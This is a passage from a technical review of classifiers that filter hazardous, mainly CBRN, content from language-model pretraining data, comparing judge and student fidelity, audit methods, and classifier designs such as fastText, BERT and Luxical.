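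student's accuracy = judge's accuracy + share of documents it corrects − share it spoils

and the student beats its judge whenever it corrects more verdicts than it spoils.

Independence rarely holds, because the documents that confuse the judge tend to be the ones the student is unsure about. How much the student corrects depends on the kind of error. Suppose a judge reads 1,000 similar vaccine protocols and wrongly calls 100 of them hazardous, more or less at random. A student trained on all 1,000 can't distinguish those 100 from the rest, so it will probably call every protocol harmless and correct all 100 errors. But if the judge flags every protocol that names a certain virus, the student can learn that rule and repeat the error, and its agreement with the judge would be very high. Some training methods reduce the damage from wrong labels, but you can't tell from the agreement rate whether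 they are needed.

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, give a real example with text. They trained a network to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then trained a student on its outputs. The teacher was right on 79.4% of reviews and the student on 80.4%, and they agreed on 86.5%. These figures imply that the student corrected the teacher on about 7.3% of reviews and introduced errors on about 6.3%. If its disagreements had been independent of the teacher's errors, the student would have been right on only 71%. A group of five networks was a better teacher and left the student fewer errors to correct. Agreement rose to 90.8%, but the student was a point less accurate than its teacher.

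The agreement rate is nearly useless when the hazard is rare. Suppose the judge flags 100 documents out of 10,000 and the student also flags 100, of which 60 are the same. They agree on 99.2% of documents. A student that never flagged anything would agree on 99.0%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, separates the two:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement in the first case is 98.02%, so kappa is 0.60. For the student that flags nothing, it is 0.

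Kappa is calculated from verdicts, which require a threshold, but a developer usually picks the threshold after seeing the scores. Spearman's rank correlation compares how the judge and the student rank the documents, without a threshold. It equals 1 if the rankings are identical, even if all the student's scores are half as large. Most documents in a web corpus are harmless, so the correlation over the whole corpus mostly reflects how the harmless documents are ranked. It can therefore be high even when the student ranks the few thousand documents near the top poorly, so it is better to calculate it on those alone.

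Calibration matters when a developer reads the scores as probabilities. If a student is calibrated, about 70% of the documents it scores at 0.7 are hazardous. If the judge would flag 70% of those documents, the student is calibrated to the judge, but it may still be badly calibrated to the truth. Stanton and colleagues also compared the teacher's and student's full sets of probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p × log(p / q) over the classes, where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. The divergence is zero only if the two sets match exactly. When the teacher was a group of networks, the student with the highest fidelity was always the best calibrated but not always the most accurate.

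High agreement may also occur without imitation. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three unrelated models that are right 55%, 75% and 95% of the time. The weakest can agree with the strongest on at most 60% of cases, while the middle one must agree with it on at least 70%, although neither learned anything from it. As a control, they trained a second student in the same way but with an unrelated teacher. It often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as that teacher's own student did. No hazard filter published so far includes such a control.

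The same caution applies to agreement between judges. In *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), five language models from different companies sorted 3,133 prompts into requests for code and requests for knowledge. The paper compares the judges only with each other, with no human baseline, so a mistake shared by all five would count as full agreement.

### Why students drift from their judges

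A student model can fail to match its teacher even with the same capacity and many training examples. In an easy test, Stanton and colleagues trained a small network on 200 images of handwritten digits, then trained a second network with the same architecture on the first one's outputs for the full training set and up to 700,000 more images. The two agreed on over 99% of test images. On a harder task with photographs in 100 classes, agreement between a teacher and student with the same architecture stayed below 80%, even with many extra synthetic images.

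Lack of capacity can't explain a gap between identical networks, and doubling the student's depth raised agreement by only two or three points. The choice of training images wasn't the main problem either. With a group of five networks as the teacher, the best of many ways of altering the images reached 86% agreement.

The student often failed to match the teacher even on the images it was training on. When Stanton and colleagues raised the number of passes through the data from 300 to 5,000, agreement on the training images rose only from 79% to 83%. The student reached nearly full agreement when they started it 37.5% of the way from random weights to the teacher's weights, but not when they started it 25% of the way. So weights that closely matched the teacher's predictions existed, but ordinary training led to different ones.

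Later work finds that fidelity, or how closely a student matches its teacher, matters more in some settings than in others. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) again found that no student matched its teacher perfectly, but on small datasets the students that matched more closely gained more from distillation. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a weak, statistically insignificant link between fidelity and performance in language models. That study compared written answers to mathematics problems and instructions, where two models can word the same correct answer differently. The result for small datasets seems closer to hazard filtering because hazardous examples are scarce, but it comes from networks that learned from copies of themselves.

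Document filters have further reasons for a gap, and these experiments barely touch them:

- *Capacity.* Identical networks say little about an encoder with 150 million parameters learning from a model hundreds of times larger. The judge may know that an obscure compound is a precursor to a nerve agent. If no training document makes the connection, the student has no way to learn it.
- *Truncated input.* As with HarmFormer, the passage behind the judge's label may lie beyond the student's input limit.
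- *Too few positives.* Many different rules fit a handful of hazardous examples, and the student may settle on one that fails elsewhere. This is probably part of why the FineWeb-Edu student recognised only one of 125 top-scoring pages.
- *Lost reasoning.* For *ExpGuard* (2026), a moderation system for specialised subjects, three large models each had to write out their reasoning before labelling a text. A student trained only on the final labels has to guess which of a page's features mattered.

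In most filters, students also get less information per document than the students in Stanton and colleagues' study, which saw the teacher's probability for every class. A plain "yes" doesn't show how close the judge was to answering "no". Combining several judges could help, since students in the film-review test matched groups of networks more closely than single ones. But developers who combine judges often discard the texts on which the judges disagree. The *ExpGuard* team dropped the 4.8% of its specialised examples for which no two of the three models chose the same category. If developers also test only on the remaining examples, fidelity will look higher than it is on a corpus that still contains the ambiguous ones.

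### Anthropic's comparison

Chen and colleagues tried several ways to detect CBRN content. A constitution here is a written list of content to restrict and content to permit.

| Method | How it detects harmful text | Model it runs on |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuned classifier | Learned from labelled harmful and harmless examples | A model much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Prompted judge | Checks the text against a CBRN constitution | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
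| Prompted judge, second version | The same, with a constitution on a different aspect of CBRN | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Holdout loss, finetuned | A model trained on harmful documents predicts the text much better than the original model does | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Holdout loss, prompted | The same, but with harmful documents in the model's prompt instead of further training | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| fastText | Learned from single words and pairs of words | A tiny classifier, orders of magnitude cheaper than the small model |
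| Named entities | Counts how densely the text uses names from a list | None, only a text search |

The team had no labelled test documents, so it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some. The model answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU to produce harmless documents, and a version without safety training answered WMDP questions to produce harmful ones. The prompted judge had the highest F1, at 0.96, followed by the small finetuned classifier at 0.94. The named-entity list had no F1 because it covers only part of the hazard.

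These two scores don't determine fidelity. If the test set was balanced, they correspond to errors on roughly 4% and 6% of documents, so the two classifiers could disagree on as few as 2% of documents, if they mostly made the same mistakes, or as many as 10%, if they made none in common. The judge may also have had an advantage, because the same model wrote the documents it was judging.

The small classifier didn't learn from the judge's verdicts, so the two aren't strictly student and teacher either. For its training method, Chen's team points to *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which describes classifiers that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The method starts from a constitution that, for chemical weapons, restricts topics such as acquiring controlled chemicals and permits others such as high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training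 writes questions across all the categories, then harmful and harmless answers to them. The label therefore comes from what the model was asked to write, not from a judge reading the text afterwards. Another prompted model removes accidental refusals, and further steps translate and paraphrase the examples to add variety.

Sharma and colleagues preferred finetuned classifiers to prompted ones because they could fix a classifier's weaknesses by adding training examples, and because a specialised model needs less computation. A page of rules is easy to revise, and the examples can then be regenerated to match. But the researchers designed the method for conversations, while a pretraining corpus consists of papers, forum threads and product pages.

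Sonnet was too expensive to run over the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues used the small classifier. They trained pairs of medium-sized models from scratch, one on unfiltered and one on filtered text. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool to keep the number of documents equal. At the threshold of 0.939, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (both ±0.4 points). Random guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance, or 33%. If the margins are standard errors, the true reduction probably lies between 22% and 44%.

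Performance did not drop significantly at that threshold in general knowledge, natural science, code, prose or mathematics, although the mathematics results were noisy. When the team filtered too aggressively, performance fell most in natural science. The team chose the threshold after comparing results on the same tests, which tends to make the chosen threshold look slightly better than it is.

O'Brien's strictest filters removed about 60% of the above-chance WMDP score, but with a different model, a different corpus and only biology questions. Both results could occur with a filter that misses many hazardous documents. Chen and colleagues read samples of the flagged text and found the kind of content they wanted to remove, which supports the filter's precision but doesn't measure its recall.

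### Why adding the judge made the filter worse

The team also tried adding the named-entity list as a parallel way to flag documents. This brought no consistent benefit, perhaps because the small classifier already caught most documents with those names. Running the small classifier and the prompted judge as two steps raised the WMDP score slightly above the unfiltered model's, instead of lowering it further.

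Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic test documents. This is probably true, and it is a good reason to distrust the ranking of 0.96 over 0.94. But it doesn't fully explain why the judge failed, because the small classifier faced the same change. If the classifier was trained on generated text, one would expect it to do worse on real web pages than a large general model.

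They also suggest that harm is too nuanced to specify in a simple prompt, whereas a finetuned model can learn from examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a filter for chatbot prompts, offers some support for this. Its developers use a constitution to generate harmless examples that share the topic and vocabulary of harmful ones but differ in intent because, they argue, a list of categories doesn't determine the boundary between harmful and harmless. But the small classifier's examples also came from a written constitution, so they can't contain much about harm beyond what was already in the constitution and the model that wrote them. This explanation would be easy to test by putting some of the labelled examples into the judge's prompt.

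Part of the answer may be that the second step could clear flagged documents but not flag new ones. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so it presumably checked only the documents the small classifier had flagged. If each classifier independently caught 90% of hazardous documents, the two steps together would catch 81%. To compare the filters fairly, a developer would have to lower the threshold in the first step until both filters removed the same amount of text.

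The benchmark may also have understated how well the judge worked. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP tests proxy knowledge that isn't unsafe in itself. A judge that correctly cleared ordinary virology papers would therefore leave in text that raises the score. If so, the two-step filter could be better at finding weapons instructions and still look worse on the test.

Neither account explains a score higher than the unfiltered model's. Noise might explain it, because each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points and two equally capable models could easily differ by 0.6. The replacement documents might also have raised the score if they contained useful science.

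Expert labels on a few hundred documents that the small classifier flagged and the judge cleared would do much to settle the question. If many were hazardous, the judge was failing on real text, either because of its prompt or because the documents were unfamiliar. If nearly all were harmless, the judge was classifying them correctly, and filters were getting credit on WMDP for removing harmless science.

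In a later post, Anthropic called filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces a single model with one fixed set of capabilities. This objection would apply even if the classifier made no errors.

### How to audit a filter

Experts can compare any student and judge in the same way, by reading only the documents that the two label differently. Where the labels match, both are right or both are wrong, so those documents don't affect which is more accurate. Suppose the two disagree on 300 documents in a random sample of 10,000. Experts read those 300 instead of all 10,000, and side with the judge on 180 and with the student on 120. The judge is then right on 60 more documents than the student, which makes it 0.6 percentage points more accurate on the sample.

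Finding out what both of them missed is much harder. The direct method is to draw documents at random from those the filter kept and have experts read them. If a share p of the kept documents is hazardous, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest share that a clean sample leaves plausible, at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3 / n

A developer who checks 10,000 kept documents and finds no hazardous ones can conclude only that at most about 0.03% of the kept documents are hazardous. In a corpus of 410 million, that could be up to about 120,000 hazardous documents.

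| Kept documents checked, none hazardous | Highest plausible share | Hazardous documents in 410 million | Expert time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 123,000 | 170 hours |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 12,300 | 1,700 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 1,230 | 17,000 hours |

The clean audit in the first row is barely evidence that the filter did anything. Minder's audit implied that about 0.03% of the documents in that team's corpus were severe before any filtering. At that rate, a sample of 10,000 unfiltered documents would contain no severe ones about 5% of the time.

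A developer can use a clean sample to calculate a minimum recall if they also know how many hazardous documents the filter removed. If experts had confirmed, from a sample of the removed documents, that about 390,000 were hazardous, and at most 123,000 more remained, recall would be at least 76%.

A judge could check a million documents for about $1,700 at the price Li's team paid for its single prompt. It must be a different judge from the one that labelled the training data, which would miss the same hazards that its labels trained the student to miss. The audit would then measure only the student's agreement with that judge again. An independent judge would also miss some hazards. If it caught 79% of hazardous pages, as Mendu's did of toxic ones, finding none in a sample of 10,000 would be consistent with up to about 156,000 hazardous documents, instead of the 123,000 for a judge that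 caught them all. Weighting the sample by score, as Pinterest does, would save expert time.

Developers can also plant known hazardous documents in the corpus before filtering. If they plant 300 and the filter catches them all, its miss rate for documents of that kind is probably below 1%. This takes far less work than searching for rare misses, but it can't show whether the filter misses kinds of hazard that nobody thought to plant.

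### What other developers disclose

Few developers publish even as much as Anthropic did. OpenAI says in its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) that it used its moderation service and "safety classifiers" to remove several kinds of harmful training data, including CBRN material. The moderation classifier that Markov's team described in 2022 had no category for weapons, so the safety classifiers presumably removed the CBRN material, but the card doesn't describe them. OpenAI adds that most of the effective safety measures come after pretraining, because filtering alone can't address nuanced harms that depend on context.

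A year later, OpenAI released two open-weight models. The pretraining data section of OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has one sentence on the filter, which states that OpenAI reused GPT-4o's CBRN filters, with a focus on hazardous biology. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) adds that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets by about half. OpenAI then trained the larger model to be as dangerous as the company could make it, but the model still fell short of OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological and chemical capability. This is useful evidence about the model, but it doesn't show how much the filter contributed, because there was no unfiltered version for comparison. Even with one, the halved datasets would make the filter's effect harder to isolate.

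Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) mentions "considerable safety filtering" of pretraining data but gives no figures. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) presents an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Reflection removed duplicates, personal data and sexually explicit or similar content, and left "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future models. This suggests that it did not filter Beam's corpus specifically for weapons content.

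None of these documents gives an agreement rate, a precision or a recall, so outsiders can't judge how faithful or accurate the filters are. Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, said that AI companies avoid revealing details of pretraining for competitive reasons and because of copyright risks (Goldman, 2025, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*). A company could still run its filter on a public corpus such as FineWeb and publish how often the filter agreed with its judge and with experts. It could release only the totals, since scores for individual pages might guide people to the most dangerous ones.

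## 2025 to 2026: choosing the small classifier

Filter developers have chosen very different small classifiers. The DCLM team used fastText, Penedo and colleagues added a linear layer to an encoder they left unchanged, and O'Brien and colleagues retrained a whole encoder. fastText runs at least ten times as fast as the encoders but discards the most information about a page before scoring it.

### From a page to a score

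fastText averages the vectors v₁ to vₙ of a page's n words and short word sequences, then applies weights w and a constant b:

score = σ((w · v₁ + … + w · vₙ) / n + b)

where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Each word or word pair therefore adds a fixed amount, whatever surrounds it. "Disinfect the cells before growing the virus" and "disinfect the virus before growing the cells" share five of their six word pairs, so they get nearly the same score. fastText has no length limit, but dividing by n dilutes the evidence. A dangerous paragraph that makes up a twentieth of a page has only a twentieth of the influence.

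*Luxical* (2025), from the data company DatologyAI, describes a student model that counts how often each of about two million common five-token sequences occurs on a page. It gives rarer sequences more weight, and a small neural network then turns the counts into a vector of 192 numbers. Nearly all the counts for any one page are zero, so the network's first layer only adds up a few columns of weights, which an ordinary CPU can do quickly. The team trained the network on 50 million web pages to reproduce the similarities that a much slower encoder computed between them. A small classifier then scores the vectors.

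Unlike fastText, this network can respond to combinations of clues, but it still loses word order beyond five tokens. Its vocabulary contains only the most frequent sequences in a sample of the web, so the name of an obscure compound may well be missing, which would be a serious gap in a weapons filter.

An encoder such as BERT computes each word's vector from the words around it, so it can distinguish the two sentences about disinfecting. The simplest way to use one is to freeze its weights and fit a linear layer or small network to its output. Such a student can use only the distinctions that the encoder already makes. If a vaccine protocol and a weapons protocol have nearly the same vector, a linear layer will struggle to separate them. But the developer can store the vectors and rescore the corpus with little compute whenever the definition of the hazard changes. In *Luxical*'s pipeline,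 the final scoring step took less than 0.25% of the running time.

Full finetuning changes the encoder's own weights, so it can learn distinctions that the original vectors lacked. A finetuned encoder takes about as much compute to run as a frozen one, but a new definition of "hazardous" means running it over the whole corpus again. It can also more easily learn coincidental patterns in the training sample, such as a writing style that happens to go with one label. Whether frozen or finetuned, BERT accepts at most 512 tokens and ModernBERT at most 8,192.

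A small generative model writes its labels as text. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a public corpus of 24 trillion tokens, Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B labelled about 105 million pages for 12 properties, including subject, document type and technical correctness. The team then trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model from the same family to write all 12 labels at once. A written label has no score, so a developer who wants to set a threshold has to extract the probability that the model gave to that label.

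Most of the speedup came from shortening the answers. Using a model 64 times smaller made labelling only 3.6 times as fast. Cutting the average answer from 791 tokens to 51 then made it another ten times as fast, and leaving out the prompt made it another 40% faster. Replacing the written answer with a classification layer would have made it another 2.7 times as fast, but the team left that for later.

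### Speed, length and accuracy

Few teams have timed several student models on the same pages. Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay (2026) did so in *MoganBert-TR* while filtering Turkish web pages. The table combines their measurements with those from *Luxical* and *Essential-Web*.

| Measured by | Classifier | Longest input | Speed | Accuracy measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yılmaz and colleagues | fastText | No limit | 8,880 documents/s | 94.4% agreement with BERT on two labels |
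| Yılmaz and colleagues | Finetuned BERT | 512 tokens | 96.5 documents/s | 70.7% agreement with the judge on six labels |
| *Luxical* | fastText from DCLM | No limit | 19.0 MiB/s | Language model trained on its selection scored 36.4% on MMLU |
| *Luxical* | Small network on *Luxical* vectors | No limit | 23.1 MiB/s | 36.4%, same test |
| *Luxical* | FineWeb-Edu student, on a frozen encoder | 512 tokens | 1.6 MiB/s | 36.4%, same test |
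| *Essential-Web v1.0* | 0.5-billion-parameter labeller | 32,768 tokens | 70 documents/s per GPU | Kappa of 0.71 with two other language models |
| *Essential-Web v1.0* | Its judge, Qwen2.5-32B | 32,768 tokens | 1.4 documents/s per GPU | Kappa of 0.74, same test |

Speeds from different sources can't be compared because the hardware and software differed. fastText was 92 times as fast as an encoder in the Turkish test but only 12 times as fast in *Luxical*'s, where the encoder ran on a GPU. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) reports 84 to 93 texts per second for ModernBERT and about one to five for most classifiers built on generative models. The *Essential-Web* labeller was much faster than those generative classifiers, probably because it wrote short answers and ran on software designed for large batches.

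The *Essential-Web* labeller's average kappa hides large differences from the judge on individual properties. The labeller's kappa was 0.27 for spotting text damaged during extraction, compared with the judge's 0.74, and 0.48 for spotting missing content, compared with 0.66. For technical correctness it was higher than the judge's, at 0.72 compared with 0.52. The reference labels came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not people, so a higher kappa doesn't prove that the labeller was more often right. A developer who added "hazardous" as a thirteenth property would have to check it separately.

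A faster classifier saves less money than these ratios suggest. Penedo's encoder took 6,000 GPU-hours to process 15 trillion tokens, and *MiniCPM4* estimates that fastText would take under 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 CPUs. O'Brien and colleagues used about 15,600 GPU-hours to train a model on 550 billion tokens. At that rate, training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 425,000 GPU-hours, and running the encoder would add only 1.4% to that total. Speed matters more to a team that tries dozens of quality filters than to one that runs a hazard filter once or twice.

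Producing the judge's labels can take more compute than running the student. At 1.4 pages per second per GPU, labelling the 105 million *Essential-Web* pages would take about 21,000 GPU-hours. The team later found that training on about a seventh of the data gave similar agreement.

### Rathi and Radford's medical filter

Rathi and Radford made the most detailed comparison of small classifiers for removing a subject from pretraining data, using medicine as their proxy domain. They trained language models on FineWeb-Edu because even their largest, with 1.8 billion parameters, did poorly on medical questions after training on ordinary FineWeb. They counted clinical information, drugs and virology as medicine, but not psychiatry, public health or non-medical biochemistry. They wanted the models to stay good at biology.

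They filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the text in those documents was medical according to their token labels. Only about 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens, so a document filter would also leave many short medical passages in place.

Rathi and Radford labelled tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. Many features respond to a recognisable subject, such as health information or research on a particular drug. Their autoencoder had about 16,000 features and came from earlier work on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. Claude 3.5 Haiku described each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 used the descriptions to decide which features were medical. After the team discarded features with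 unreliable descriptions, 600 remained.

A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were four or more standard deviations above their average activity. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated any medical feature, so it could cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". With this method, the judge had to assess thousands of short descriptions instead of millions of tokens. The team chose the cutoffs mostly by looking at the results, and the labels still contained systematic errors.

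Running Gemma and the autoencoder over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so Rathi and Radford trained student models on 8.2 million labelled tokens, half of them medical. The tokens came from 128,000 documents, about three quarters of them academic. For the document classifier, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled the same documents directly.

A token such as "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program, and the words that show which is meant can come before or after it. Ordinary generative models use only the words before it. Rathi and Radford therefore trained pairs of small models, one reading forwards and one backwards, and joined their vectors. They then fitted a linear probe (a linear classifier on frozen vectors) to each pair and to two encoders.

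| Model under the probe | F1 on validation set, mostly academic | F1 on test set, all web pages |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, 395 million parameters | 0.794 | 0.812 |
| New encoder trained on FineWeb-Edu, 65 million | 0.808 | 0.834 |
| Two-directional model, 61 million | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| The same, with half its training text from PubMed, a database of medical papers | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| The same, 113 million | 0.844 | 0.885 |
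| The same, 224 million | 0.856 | 0.894 |

Rathi and Radford conclude that small specialised models beat large general ones. The 65-million-parameter encoder and the smallest pair support this, but the final model may not be small. The 61 million parameters listed for the smallest pair cover only one direction. If the figure listed for the final model also covers only one direction, that model has about 448 million parameters in total, more than ModernBERT-large.

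The evidence that medical text helped is weaker. Adding PubMed raised F1 by 0.004 on the mostly academic validation set and lowered it by 0.003 on web pages. SciBERT and BioLinkBERT, two encoders trained on scientific papers, did worse than ModernBERT-large, though their designs are older. The biggest gain on web pages, 0.046, came from switching to the bidirectional design.

Training a new base model takes a manageable amount of compute. Training the largest pair took about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations if the team gave it as many tokens per parameter as the smallest. O'Brien and colleagues used roughly the same number to produce their judge's labels.

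Rathi and Radford chose linear probes over full finetuning because their labels were noisy, and a linear probe has less freedom than a finetuned model to learn the labels' systematic errors. They cite earlier research for this but give no results for finetuned models. ModernBERT-large's score of 0.812 is therefore for the frozen encoder, and the retrained version that O'Brien and colleagues used might have done better.

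Other comparisons favour finetuning. Henriksson and colleagues got better results in preliminary tests when they trained the whole encoder instead of only the layer on top. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026) compared finetuning with a plain linear probe on six standard datasets of short texts, using few labels, and finetuning did better on all six, by 3 to 16 points. But a probe that also used a prompt beat finetuning on four of them, so a frozen model's score depends heavily on how the developer extracts its vectors. Neither comparison used labels with the kind of systematic errors that worried Rathi and Radford.

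Their document classifier, a probe on the largest pair, reached an F1 of 0.941 on web pages, measured against Claude Sonnet 4's own labels. Classifying documents was easier than labelling tokens, but the document probe was less able than the token probe to improve on weak labels.

### Labels passed from judge to BERT to fastText

Yılmaz and colleagues needed to remove gambling pages, advertising and search-engine spam from their Turkish corpus, but no ready-made Turkish quality classifier existed. They had a language model score about 6,000 documents from 0 to 5, then trained two classifiers on the scores. fastText reached about 54% accuracy on validation documents. A finetuned Turkish BERT matched the language model's score exactly on 70.7% and came within one point on 93.9%, but the team considered it too slow to run on the whole corpus.

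They therefore used BERT to label training data for fastText. They trained a new fastText classifier on about 480,000 decisions BERT had already made to keep or discard pages. On a batch of pages that BERT hadn't seen, the new classifier made the same decision as BERT 94.4% of the time, at about 90 times the speed.

Yılmaz and colleagues describe this as a gain in speed "with no loss of accuracy", but the 94.4% measures fidelity, not accuracy. It also can't be compared with the earlier 54%, because the task had changed from six labels to two, which raises the match rate expected from random guessing from a sixth to a half.

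The paper doesn't report how often BERT's keep-or-discard decisions matched the judge's, or compare the judge's scores with human ones, so fastText's accuracy is unknown.

The larger training set probably did help. fastText has to learn from scratch what each word implies, and 6,000 documents contain few examples of most words, whereas BERT has already been pretrained on Turkish text. But a developer can now skip BERT and train fastText directly on the judge's labels, which would avoid copying BERT's errors. At the price Li's team paid for its single prompt, 480,000 labels would cost about $800.

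For a rare hazard, 94.4% agreement would be far too low. If one document in 1,000 were hazardous, a student with that agreement rate would disagree with its judge on 56 documents for every hazardous one.

### Whether a cheap student can find a rare hazard

For quality filtering, classifiers that need little compute do as well as those that need more. *Luxical* used each of three classifiers to select the best tenth of the same 600 billion tokens, then trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on each selection. All three models scored 36.4% on MMLU and had similar averages across several benchmarks, well above a model trained on unfiltered text. The classifiers were also trained on different labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of classifier design. The same problem affects Gowtham and colleagues' comparison, in which a DeBERTa encoder scored 1.9 points lower than fastText.

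*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) makes a cleaner comparison because it trains all the classifiers on the same labels, which mark the 10% of documents most similar to benchmark questions. fastText predicted these labels with 75.4% accuracy, and a 302-million-parameter model with 82.4%. But the language model trained on the documents fastText selected averaged 62.2 on ten benchmarks, while the one trained on the larger classifier's selection averaged 61.6.

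Some filters can raise benchmark scores by favouring text that contains the test questions. *Gaperon* (2025), which trained a set of French and English models, mixed benchmark questions into a corpus and found that DCLM's fastText classifier ranked all those from MMLU and a mathematics test in its top 5%. If such questions had leaked onto the web, the filter would concentrate them in the training data. This probably explains little of the 62.2, because removing text that overlapped with the benchmarks barely changed the scores in that experiment.

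The same benchmarks can't show whether a filter found particular documents. Two quality filters in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* made selections that agreed on only 32% of documents, but the resulting models were almost equally capable, as with the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers.

Henriksson and colleagues instead compared encoders by the labels they assigned. Four finetuned encoders, including a large and a small version of the same model, all had an F1 of 0.80 or 0.81 when every line of text counted equally. When every category counted equally, scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.67, so the choice of encoder seems to matter more for the rarer categories. About 86% of the original lines were clean. If the test set had the same share, labelling every line clean would have scored 0.86 on the first measure, higher than any of the four encoders. The test set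 therefore probably had a smaller share of clean lines, unless the team calculated the score in an unusual way.

Accuracy mattered more when Rathi and Radford removed a whole subject, medicine. They filtered the corpus with each of the six students in their table, removing 20% of tokens each time, and trained language models with up to 521 million parameters. Filtering with higher-F1 students made the models worse at medicine for a given loss on other text. But medicine is far more common in FineWeb-Edu than weapons instructions are on the web, so the result may not apply to filtering those instructions. *DETER* (2026), which adds training that pushes a model away from medical text, doesn't settle this because it also uses medicine as the proxy and didn't systematically vary the classifier's quality.

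*Essential-Web* has the most relevant evidence on rare subjects. It collected pages from websites that people had confirmed were mainly about mathematics, then measured how many of those pages each classifier found among about 100 million web documents.

| Classifier | Share of known mathematics pages found | Share of all documents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5-billion-parameter labeller | 97.6% | 0.52% |
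| fastText, threshold 0.5 | 74.6% | 3.8% |
| fastText, threshold 0.1 | 98.5% | 47.9% |

FastText had to flag almost half the web to find nearly all the mathematics. A hazard filter that flagged that much would be useless on its own. The team calls its fastText classifiers simple baselines and didn't improve them with repeated rounds of labelling, so a better one could narrow the gap. But mathematics has distinctive vocabulary and symbols, so fastText should be able to separate it from other text more easily than it can separate dangerous biology from ordinary biology.

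Larger models may also need fewer hazardous examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam from as few as one to ten spam emails. They tested language models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and probes on the larger models generally needed fewer examples. Adding many harmless emails raised recall at a 1% false-positive rate by about nine percentage points on average. Spam is easy for a language model to recognize, and even the smallest model tested is larger than most encoders used as filters. But if the trend extends to smaller models, a small student would perform worst when hazardous examples are scarce.

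A developer can combine two students by running the slower, more accurate one only on documents that the faster one flags. O'Brien and colleagues combine a blocklist and an encoder in this way. The time saved depends on how many documents the first stage flags. At the speeds that Yılmaz and colleagues measured, BERT takes about 10,400 seconds to score a million documents and fastText about 113. If fastText passed 3.8% of documents to BERT, the two stages would take about 500 seconds, but with the mathematics classifier's recall they would miss a quarter of the target pages. If it passed 47.9%, the first stage would miss only 1.5% of the target pages, but the two stages would take about 5,100 seconds, half as long as BERT alone.

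These figures come from a Turkish quality filter and an English mathematics filter, so they only illustrate the trade-off. Chen and colleagues found that fastText scored lower than a finetuned model on weapons text, but their test documents were synthetic. For a more realistic test, a team could train each kind of student on O'Brien and colleagues' 198,184 labelled documents and compare recall at a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 on real web pages, including pages that the blocklist didn't flag.

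## 2025 to 2026: errors in the judge's labels and what training can do about them

A student learns its judge's mistakes along with its correct labels, and using a larger student doesn't remove them. GPT-4o missed 21% of the toxic pages in Mendu and colleagues' test, so a student trained on its labels would see many toxic pages marked as safe or topical. How much damage such errors do depends on where they fall:

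- *Random errors* are equally likely on any document. A judge that occasionally garbles its answer makes errors of this kind.
- *Class-dependent errors* are more common on one class than the other but otherwise random. A cautious judge might miss few hazards and flag many harmless pages, with no pattern in which pages it flags.
- *Document-dependent errors* follow the content, as when a judge flags most vaccine protocols or misses most pages about one toxin.

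### Correcting for class-dependent errors

Suppose the judge labels a share a of hazardous documents safe and a share b of safe documents hazardous. Take a group of similar documents, of which a share p are truly hazardous. The judge rightly labels p(1 − a) of the group hazardous and wrongly adds (1 − p)b. A perfect student would therefore learn the probability

observed p = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b = (1 − a − b) × p + b

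If a and b add up to less than 1, a higher true probability always gives a higher observed one, so the errors leave the ranking of documents unchanged. Only the threshold has to move. A developer who wants to remove every document with a true probability above t should set the student's threshold at

(1 − a − b) × t + b

With a at 10% and b at 0.5%, a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.4525, which hardly matters. Low thresholds change proportionally more, and the 0.0105 that O'Brien and colleagues used would become 0.0144. If b were above 1.05%, a perfect student would score every document above 0.0105, even those certain to be harmless, so that threshold would remove the whole corpus.

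Dobi and colleagues correct a measured base rate with this same formula, averaged over all documents and solved for p. Developers can also use the formula during training, by passing the student's output through it before comparing the result with the judge's label. The student's output before this step then estimates the true probability.

### Mostly wrong positives

At a base rate of 0.1%, a judge with 90% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate would label a million random documents as follows:

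| | Judge's label: hazardous | Judge's label: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Truly hazardous | 900 | 100 |
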